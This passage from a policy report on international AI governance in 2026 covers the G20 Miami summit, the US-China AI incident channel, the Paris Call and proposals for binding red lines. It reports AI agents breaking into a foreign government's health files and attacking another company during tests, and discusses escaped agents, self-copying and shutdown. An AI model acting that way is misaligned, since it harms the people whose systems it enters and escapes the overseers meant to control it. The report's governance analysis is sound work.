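The agreement is therefore weak evidence that other countries share the American view. It does show that they would rather sign a text on innovation than isolate themselves by objecting to what it leaves out. But Gold overstates how isolated the White House is on AI safety, at least on institutions, because Russia also told the Security Council that each state should decide on its own controls.

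### Preparing for Miami

The G20 leaders meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami, where the United States will ask them to formally adopt the Carolina Principles. Adoption would give the principles more political weight but no legal force.

Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a book of essays produced with the G20 Research Group, describes the summit's technology theme as "supporting super intelligence and digital innovation". On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. If the phrase appears in the Miami declaration, it will probably just mean AI, and it would not show that the leaders discussed such systems.

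The most likely outcome seems to be a declaration that endorses the principles and includes little about severe risk. Ministers have already agreed the wording, the chair doesn't want more, and adding a passage on loss of control would need American consent. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, may say something about AI if they meet in Miami, but that would be a bilateral understanding, not a G20 text.

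Other leaders clearly want to discuss AI. Xi's essay in the summit book is titled "We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance", and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, writes about AI, climate and the G20 agenda for 2027, when Britain takes over the chair. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that control of AI would be central to the discussions and that Britain would seek a single set of global standards (Borenstein and Peltz). If the leaders adopt the Carolina Principles in Miami, the United States will be able to cite the sovereignty clause in those principles against Miliband, and it can block a consensus in any case.

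### Incidents that cross borders

OpenAI's accidents weaken the case for a purely national approach. One of its models got into the files of a foreign government. After the Chapel Hill meeting, Virkkunen cited the recent attacks by rogue AI models as a reason for governments to coordinate closely.

The proposals at the Security Council were fairly modest. Bengio wanted countries to agree on a definition of AI incidents and share a system for reporting them. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could warn each other of new threats (Xinhua). Three weeks earlier, in Chapel Hill, he had supported the administration's hands-off approach. The two positions can be compatible, since someone can favour light rules on using AI and still want a warning system for the most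 dangerous models.

An alarm system wouldn't need the power to approve or ban a model, so most of the American case doesn't apply to it. It wouldn't delay a new drug or let China decide what an American company may sell. The concern about drift still applies, but it is a prediction, and the United States could refuse to take the next step.

Washington's best reply is that countries can share warnings without creating a new institution. Government testing bodies already work together in an international network, Canada and Britain have their own partnership on AI security, and the United States has made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. The Carolina Principles themselves encourage countries to cooperate voluntarily and share good practice. Simple national measures might also have helped Australia more than a committee in Geneva. If American law had required OpenAI to report the Medicare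 breach to the US government within days, an official could have called the Australian government.

This is convincing in principle, but the arrangements in place that summer did not work that way. Australia is one of Washington's closest intelligence partners, yet it heard about the breach only from OpenAI, twelve weeks late and eight days after endorsing the Chapel Hill texts. The June order might not have helped either, because it concerns models a company is about to release, and both incidents arose from OpenAI's own research and testing.

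Direct arrangements also favour countries with something to offer in return. The G20's 19 member countries could form 171 pairs, but each country would mainly need a line to the United States and another to China. Britain can get one because it has a respected testing body and shares intelligence. A country with neither has less to bargain with and may also be less able to detect an attack by itself.

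Both sides can cite the Financial Stability Board as a precedent. The G20 set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis, and it brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. In the week of the Chapel Hill meeting, its chair told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. Stan finds the timing awkward for Washington, because the warning came through the kind of multilateral body the United States was arguing against.

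The administration could answer that the Board already existed and was dealing with AI in its own sector, which is how the Carolina Principles recommend handling a new technology. But governments created the Board because national supervisors had missed dangers that built up across borders. It cannot bind its members, and it has not become the central authority that Kratsios warns about. It covers only finance, so it could warn banks about a model that breaks into payment systems, but an AI agent that got into a health ministry's files would be outside its remit.

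## The case for a United States–China understanding first

In the same week that Kratsios warned the Security Council about drifting towards global governance, his government agreed with China to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Some scholars and officials in both countries argue that the two powers should first settle a few matters between themselves, and that other governments can then build on the result.

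### Why start with two countries

The United States and China are home to nearly all frontier developers and most of the world's large-scale AI computing power. A limit that both accepted would cover most of the models that could do severe harm, even if no other government signed it. An agreement without them would cover hardly any of those models, however many other countries signed it.

A narrow bargain doesn't require the United States and China to trust each other or to agree about AI in general. Neither gains if a terrorist group uses a model to make a pathogen, or if one side mistakes an escaped AI agent for a military attack. A direct line between the two governments also avoids most American objections to international bodies.

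The idea is older than the current talks. In 2020 Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who then led the Brookings Institution, wrote together that their countries could reduce the risks of AI, particularly in war. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison made a similar case in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023, drawing on the history of nuclear arms control. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports a more self-interested reason from former US officials, that safety talks would teach Washington about China's advances and weak points, though China would presumably learn something about American ones too.

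Presidents Xi and Trump have both made this case. The Chinese service of the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) reported that Xi told Trump in September that two major AI powers could compete but had even more scope to cooperate. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, is a less obvious supporter. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that two weeks earlier he had said "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

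Unofficial meetings helped prepare for talks between the two governments. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have worked together on AI and security since October 2019, according to the centre's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Computer scientists have held their own series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, since October 2023. Participants include Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. It is hard to trace a government's decision to such meetings, but people like Fu and Allen knew the officials who would later have to negotiate.

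### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

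According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw its AI talks with the United States partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. No second round followed before Biden left office.

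The main result of that period came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is still the clearest joint statement the two countries have made about a use of AI. The United States gave up little by agreeing, because it had made the same promise on its own in 2022, but the statement put China's president on record too.

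The statement covers only the decision to launch, not the systems that inform it, so either country could still let AI interpret the radar data on which a president would have perhaps ten minutes to act. It is a political commitment with no means of verification, and Biden left office two months after it was made.

### Trade officials take over in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. They planned four meetings for the year, in Beijing, Washington, Shenzhen and Miami. Bessent called that frequency historic, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

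The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the talks in 2024, and the Treasury led it in 2026. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the planned 2026 talks as the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office. They took place in New York during a round of trade consultations (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

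One advantage of giving the work to trade negotiators is that they have the presidents' attention and already meet often. But they don't test models. In *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Asia Society argues that without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' backing "produces a channel rather than a process".

### Two versions of the September agreement

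Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet that night, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its version the next day as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight items. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording, which differs only slightly.

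| Subject | White House wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | The same |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |

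The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's ministry kept writing "AI", as did the state news agency in its November report of Xi's remarks. The difference in wording probably doesn't matter in practice, as long as officials on both sides know they mean the same technology.

More importantly, both governments promised to exchange views and create a channel, but neither promised to limit anything. This falls well short of the bargain Kissinger and Allison had in mind, though it could be a first step towards one.

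### What nobody has defined

Neither version explains what counts as an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was also unclear what notice each side would give the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

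The incidents of 2026 show why the definition matters. Suppose OpenAI's model had got into a Chinese health insurance portal instead of an Australian one, and had accessed non-public files but no personal data. If the channel is only for threats to national security, as the Americans proposed, US officials could reasonably decide not to call. Chinese officials who discovered the intrusion themselves might disagree.

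Timing is just as much of a problem, as OpenAI's late notice to Australia showed. A government can pass on a warning only after it receives one, so the channel will be slow unless each country requires its developers to report accidents quickly to its authorities.

Chinese negotiators seem to be aware of these gaps. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. It suggested that they:

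- define "major risk" and decide which kinds of model behaviour are a serious loss of control
- agree which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report
- give other countries a voice in the discussion

The second item would turn a phone line into something closer to an obligation, which Washington may not want. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

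### Did the November round take place?

There is no public sign that the round of talks scheduled for November took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release. A week later EconoTimes still described the talks as due. On 24 November, after the Shenzhen meeting, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still listed the round as scheduled for that month. Neither government seems to have announced a separate meeting or a result by early December. The two sides may have met quietly, or they may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange.

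According to the American account, the presidents agreed in that conversation, on 19 November, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Bessent described the agreement to CNBC, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported his remarks.

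This pledge would be much broader than the Lima statement, but the evidence for it is weaker. The Chinese report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), says Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" but does not mention the armed forces. Bessent referred at times to "any" military decision and at times to "major" actions. A pledge covering only "major" actions may allow a general to order an attack in which a thousand drones choose their own targets, while one covering "any" decision probably would not. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

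### What the 1963 hotline did

Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was a pair of teleprinters. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, translate and decode, while both sides' forces were on alert. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to install a direct link. They chose written messages, which are harder to misunderstand than speech through an interpreter, and operators tested the line every hour.

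The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft in the area were going to help the ship. Soviet leaders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

An AI agent could cause the same kind of confusion. Suppose engineers at a Chinese power company found an intruder working from American servers. It might be an American intelligence operation or an agent that had escaped from a company's test, and the two could look identical for days. If it were an escaped agent, the United States could prevent retaliation by quickly telling China so, along with how to recognise the agent and when the developer would shut it down.

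The comparison has limits, because in 1963 each government knew what its own missiles were doing, whereas a private developer would probably be the first to know about a runaway agent. The other side would also have to believe the message. A government would call a deliberate attack an accident too, and Bessent already alleges that "dangerous" Chinese models have played a part in cyberattacks. A record of accurate warnings about small incidents would help, which is a good reason to set a low threshold for using the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly want the two governments to form a habit of talking before they need it.

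The hotline did not limit any weapons either. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew roughly tenfold over the next two decades. Limits came from separate negotiations, beginning with a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963. Abiri wants the AI dialogue to address limits as well, by discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

### Chips, tariffs and soybeans

Critics worry that either government could trade AI safety for something it wants more. Bessent, who would have to complain about a dangerous Chinese model, is also trying to close a trade deal with China. His portfolio includes tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American soybeans and coal. China could ask for advanced chips in return for cooperation on safety, and Brookings lists the link to chip controls among the questions the two sides need to settle.

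So far there isn't much evidence of such a trade. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The presidents still met three days later, and there are no reports that China withdrew from the AI channel. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found the arguments over chips unresolved, so Washington had at least not given way on them.

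The link to trade could also protect the dialogue, since a government that walks out of one set of talks puts the others at risk. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make the recent stability more durable (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). But this protection lasts only as long as the trade truce. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal to test the truce.

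### When China stops answering

China has a record of cutting contacts when relations worsen. In August 2022, it cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting on AI, China suspended arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Taiwan came up again in Shenzhen, where Xi warned Trump to avoid "major setbacks".

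These cases are strong evidence against relying on a dialogue, which either side can suspend to show displeasure. They are somewhat weaker evidence against an alarm channel, because a government that ignores a warning about an AI agent inside its own power grid mainly harms itself, and the hotline with Moscow stayed open through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The two governments could make the channel more reliable by giving it its own duty officers, testing it daily, and agreeing in writing not to suspend it over other disputes. They have not announced any of these steps.

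Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, was also worried that China had yet to set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, leaving the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. It wrote that strategic competition could overshadow the talks unless both governments matched their policies to their stated aims.

### The countries left out

Australia, the victim in the Medicare case, was not a party to the September deal. A line between Washington and Beijing would help Australia only if one of them chose to pass a warning on. Smaller countries also fear that two powers will write rules to suit their own companies and present those rules to everyone else as settled.

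Defenders of the bilateral route can cite the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as evidence that a few powers can reach agreement faster than a large conference. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it in Moscow in under two weeks, after years of wider talks had stalled, and more than a hundred countries later joined.

But China refused to join the treaty, denouncing it as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly, and tested its first bomb in October 1964. No country other than the United States and China is as close to building frontier AI today as China was to building a bomb then, so a similar refusal would matter less for now. That could change if the technology becomes cheaper or capable open-weight models spread. The two governments could reduce the resentment with little sacrifice by promising to warn any third country affected by an incident.

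## The case for a coalition of willing states and companies

Countries outside the talks between Washington and Beijing do not have to wait for the outcome. France, Canada, Norway and several other middle powers (influential states other than the United States and China) argue that governments ready to do more about frontier AI should start now and let others join later. They also want developers to sign alongside them, since an American company can make commitments that the US government won't.

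### Why middle powers want to start now

In November 2025, Bengio and other researchers proposed that mid-sized economies develop advanced AI together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) quotes their warning that countries without frontier models, or the hardware to train them, will have to choose "between dependence and weakness". In June 2026, an American order cut off all users' access to two leading models, which made the warning look less theoretical.

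According to a Xinhua report carried by the Global Times, Macron told the General Assembly in September 2026 that every region should have its own computing power and language models, and should "build the capacity to audit these models" instead of relying on a few companies. He also said that France meant to take part in the AI race. The middle powers therefore have mixed motives, as do the two powers they want to depend on less.

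In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms manufacturers had announced that they were losing control of their products. This is a good argument for acting early, but Norway can inspect an arms factory on its own soil, while most of the companies that worry Støre are in California.

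Supporters can point to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Disarmament talks that required consensus had stalled, so in 1996 Canada invited willing governments to write a ban without the others. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, yet the international trade in these mines almost ended. The treaty has held up less well where a member faces a hostile neighbour outside it. Finland left in January 2026 because of the threat from Russia.

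### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered at the UN. By then, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had joined, including those of Germany, Spain, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later the total was 21 countries and the Commission (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The original list did not include France, Britain, Japan, the United States or China.

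The full text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and should give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
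3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and call governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

In their last request, the leaders returned to thresholds, which ministers had promised in Seoul to work on but which then disappeared from the summit texts. But the leaders asked governments only to explore creating an institution. Their first request is also odd, because they asked companies for mandatory testing. Only a government can make a test mandatory, and the leaders did not promise to pass such a law themselves.

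Even so, the appeal supports the argument for a coalition. Less than three weeks earlier, ministers from Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the EU had accepted the Carolina Principles, which set no expectations for developers before a release. Leaders from the same governments then signed the appeal, in which they asked for a good deal, so the principles evidently reflected what they could get at the G20, not all they wanted. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination at the UN and added that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

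### Who signed in Paris

Seven weeks later Macron tried to turn such appeals into commitments. On 9 November he brought together around 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists these signatories:

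- **States:** France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland, Bahrain and Sierra Leone
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Cohere, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Domyn

The published lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. It also names the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch list, and four research and civil society groups, including Bengio's organisation, LawZero. Neither government explains why only the Canadian list includes Sakana AI.

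*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names the United States, China, Google and Meta as absentees but does not give their reasons. Germany, Italy and the EU are also missing from the Dutch list, as are xAI and every Chinese developer. On the day, Macron posted that he had obtained commitments "de tous" (from everyone), which was an exaggeration. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign.

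The American absence fits what Washington has said all year. The declaration cites the Call for Control as part of its groundwork, and that text asks governments to explore the kind of institution that Kratsios opposes. China objects to small groups and prefers the UN. The absence of Germany and the EU is harder to explain. Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had signed the Call for Control, which is more demanding on testing than the declaration, so it seems unlikely that they stayed out because they dislike the principle. Germany's Black Forest Labs and Italy's Domyn signed the declaration even though their governments did not.

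Google's absence is a serious gap, since it builds frontier models and had signed the Seoul commitments. Companies that want to show goodwill can also do so elsewhere. In late September, AI companies met at the White House and signed a "moral" accord on policing themselves (Euronews, *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle*, 2026).

### What the signatories promised

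The Paris Call is a voluntary text with three main commitments, on evaluation, accountability and information sharing. Each mixes promises with much looser wording, and the table shows the two separately.

| Subject | What signatories promise | What they merely recognise or may explore |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks; publication of non-sensitive results in a standard format; a public repository | The part that existing testing networks can play |
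| Safety standards | "Strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or accept, with independent evaluation | Nothing further |
| Liability | Nothing | The need for laws on who answers for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Openness of developers | To disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" | Nothing further |
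| Shutdown | Means of stopping models within the developer's control, including in training and internal use | Nothing further |
| Internal governance | To work on a clear structure with independent oversight | The importance of constant monitoring and of reporting lines that protect researchers |
| Open-weight models | Nothing | The risk that users strip out safeguards |
| Incidents | Information sharing, reporting and early warning, in general terms | The value of timely reports and shared categories, and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
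| Whistleblowers | Secure and confidential channels, offered by governments | Nothing further |

#### Evaluation and the shared repository

The repository could improve on the Hiroshima reporting framework, which covers developers' methods but not their models' results. If two companies published results from the same test in the same format, a government without its own laboratory could compare their models. The signatories also name the dangers they want to test for, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

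However, they set no date and name nobody to run the repository, which "could" contain attack-testing protocols and stress-test results. They also do not say who decides which findings are sensitive. Other governments would most need to know that a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, but a company would have good reason to keep the details of that finding private. A repository like this may end up holding mainly reassuring results unless governments can see the sensitive ones in confidence.

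#### Accountability and the means to shut down

"Strict compliance" is the firmest phrase in the declaration, but its force depends on what each country requires. A company selling in France must comply with the EU's AI Act. In the United States, where several of the signatories do most of their development, the government's testing framework is voluntary and secret, so strict compliance can require very little of a developer.

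The shutdown promise is more useful because it covers training and internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and both companies have now signed the declaration.

The developers promised to have a way of stopping a model but did not say what would make them use it. Stanciuc notes that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement. A developer also cannot shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. The developers acknowledged that users can alter such a model to remove its refusals, a technique known as abliteration, but did not promise to prevent it.

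OpenAI had recently set itself a higher standard in public. Sam Altman told the Security Council in September that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua. The Paris Call contains no such condition for building a system. The condition would be hard to meet, given the UN panel's finding that nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

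#### Incidents and whistleblowers

The signatories call rapid alert systems for incidents "essential", but only recognise the value of exploring whether a mechanism would help. They do want warnings to include "precursor signals", so a company might report a near miss in a test before anyone is harmed.

The Medicare case shows how little the Paris Call requires so far. The declaration has no deadline, so OpenAI could be just as late again without clearly breaking its commitment. Australia hasn't signed, and the text doesn't require signatories to warn countries outside the group.

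The promise to whistleblowers is clearer. Governments "commit to offer" channels through which employees and others can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. An engineer in London who sees colleagues ignore a dangerous test result would have somewhere to report it. But a French or Norwegian official can do little for an engineer fired in San Francisco, because American law would decide her case. The companies merely recognised the importance of reporting lines that protect their researchers.

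### Companies and their own obligations

Critics of joint declarations worry that companies will commit only to what they already do. Comparing the Call for Control with the Paris text gives this worry some support. The leaders who signed the Call in September asked for mandatory testing and enough access for evaluators. In the Paris text, which companies also signed, developers agreed to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The Paris text also reduced the idea of an international institution to the question of whether a cooperation mechanism might help.

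Company lobbying is one possible explanation, but the states were also different. Only five of the nine had signed the Call for Control at its launch: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. France, Britain or Japan may have preferred softer wording. Some passages also go further than the September text, notably those on shutdown during training and on whistleblowers. Still, a promise to keep to "existing practices" does not commit a developer to change anything, and it is hard to see why a government would have asked for that phrase.

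There is a reasonable case for including the companies. Governments cannot run a shared repository without the developers' results, and they learn about accidents inside a laboratory mostly from the people who work there. The companies have also asked for outside controls, as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes. If governments later put the coalition's commitments into law, companies that had already signed them would find it awkward to call them unworkable.

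### How far a coalition can get without Washington

Four of the seven G7 countries signed in Paris, but the United States, home to most frontier developers, did not. American companies will follow an American order over a voluntary promise, as Anthropic had to in June. If one of their AI agents got into a Canadian hospital's network and US officials told the company to keep quiet while they investigated, Canada might wait as long as Australia did for information, even though both Canada and the company had signed the declaration.

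The coalition also can't penalize a developer that stays out. Google and Meta can sell the same products in the nine countries as before, while the companies that signed take on extra reporting. That burden is light now because much of the text is optional, but the disadvantage to signatories would grow if they made their promises stricter.

Supporters reply that these governments have other ways to influence developers. The governments buy AI for hospitals, tax offices and armies, and could refuse to buy a model that no independent body has tested. Companies also want to work with Britain's testing institute. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, although using that position against an ally would be drastic. The declaration doesn't mention purchasing or chips, so the signatories have not yet agreed to use this influence.

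Companies may also find it easier to follow one standard everywhere. This argument is strongest for precautions taken before a product is adapted for different countries. If OpenAI tests whether a model can help with biological weapons because Britain and France expect it, the model's American users benefit too. A shutdown switch in a data centre likewise protects people in every country. The argument is weaker for rules on selling a finished product, because a company can skip a market. In 2024 Meta kept a new version of its Llama model out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

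The group can also extend its work to other countries. Britain and Norway agreed three days after the Paris meeting to work together on AI security and international governance, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain could take parts of the Paris text to the G20 in 2027. The shared incident categories would be a sensible place to start, since the American and Chinese governments also need them for their own alarm channel.

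## The case for binding red lines

OpenAI and Anthropic can drop the promises they made in Paris without legal penalty, and Google and Meta never made them. Some scientists, former heads of government and campaigners conclude that governments should write a few red lines, or absolute limits, into a treaty.

Advocates of binding red lines argue mostly that voluntary promises are hard to keep when the stakes rise. A promise is easy to keep while it rules out only things nobody badly wants to do, but much harder once a company has spent billions on a model that fails a safety test, or a general believes the enemy's drones already pick their own targets. A law still applies in those cases. It also binds competitors, so a company that holds back a dangerous model doesn't lose its customers to a less careful one. States can usually withdraw from a treaty, but most treaties require them to give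 notice, which at least warns everyone else.

Signing a treaty doesn't stop a state from cheating. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons in 1975 but secretly ran a huge programme to develop them for years afterwards, so advocates of red lines generally want inspections as well as a treaty.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known campaign, CeSIA and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), began in September 2025 as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have now signed the short appeal, including Bengio, Ressa, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have also signed, so support extends beyond the industry's critics and beyond the West.

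The signatories want governments to agree on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers give ten examples but don't endorse any of them, because they think scientists and diplomats should settle the wording together. Six of the examples would stop people from using AI to:

- decide on the launch of nuclear weapons
- kill people without meaningful human control
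- carry out mass surveillance or social scoring (rating citizens by their conduct)
- deceive users into thinking they are dealing with a human
- produce child sexual abuse material or manipulate children
- manipulate large populations with superhuman powers of persuasion

The other four would rule out AI systems that can:

- launch crippling cyberattacks on essential services
- help someone make weapons of mass destruction
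- copy or significantly improve themselves without permission
- keep running when people have lost control and need to shut them down

Governments have already accepted some of these limits in weaker form. The organisers point out that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation against mass surveillance and social scoring. But the recommendation isn't binding, and China, one of those members, probably runs the world's largest network of surveillance cameras. Advocates can fairly cite this as a reason for a treaty, though it also suggests that governments agree more readily to limits that haven't been defined.

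### How far governments have come

To meet their deadline, the organisers proposed that states endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and list clear, verifiable ones at the UN's Global Dialogue in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing ministers would launch them.

The New Delhi declaration does not mention risk, and the Dialogue ended with a co-chairs' summary. The leaders' appeal that Finland's president published in September includes the principle that AI must stay under human control, but it lists no prohibitions. The Paris text published by the Dutch government lists none either. By early December there was no sign of a treaty negotiation, so governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

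The campaign has made some progress among officials and experts. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* report contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and say that the same six dangers came up independently at each of their workshops. Their account of political support is less reliable. They count US Vice President JD Vance among the backers of binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris against excessive regulation.

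### What a treaty would have to define

A limit on use restricts what people do with AI, while a limit on behaviour covers what a system does, including when nobody asked it to. A limit on development stops anyone from building certain systems. Writing a one-sentence rule of each kind is easy, but defining its terms is much harder.

Take a limit on use: "No party shall allow an AI system to decide to launch a nuclear weapon." The United States and China have jointly affirmed the principle, but a treaty would have to define:

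- **"AI system":** whether this includes older automation, such as the Soviet Perimeter system, built to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership
- **"decide":** whether an officer with three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation has really made the decision
- **"launch":** whether this covers the choice of target, or the steering of a nuclear-armed drone that is already on its way

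A limit on behaviour might read "No AI system shall copy itself without permission." Negotiators would have to settle:

- **"copy":** whether the rule covers only moving a model's weights to another computer, since AI agents often start extra copies of themselves to share out ordinary work
- **"permission":** whether it must come from the developer, the user or the owner of the receiving computer, and whether a loose instruction to finish a task counts
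- **the breach itself:** whether a developer breaks the rule when a model copies itself, or as soon as the model is able to

The Global Call's example of a red line covers systems "capable of" copying themselves, which might include any model that can operate a server and access its own weights.

For development, the usual proposal is to ban superintelligence until people can control it. The Future of Life Institute published a statement to this effect in October 2025, which would keep the ban until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A treaty would need to define:

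- **"superintelligence":** President Trump has made "super intelligence" the US government's term for AI in general, so an American official might read the clause as a ban on chatbots
- **the trigger:** something measurable before the system exists, such as the computing power used in training or an ability to do AI research unaided
- **"develop":** whether small experiments count, or only large training runs
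- **"control":** what evidence is enough, who judges it, and how the ban would end

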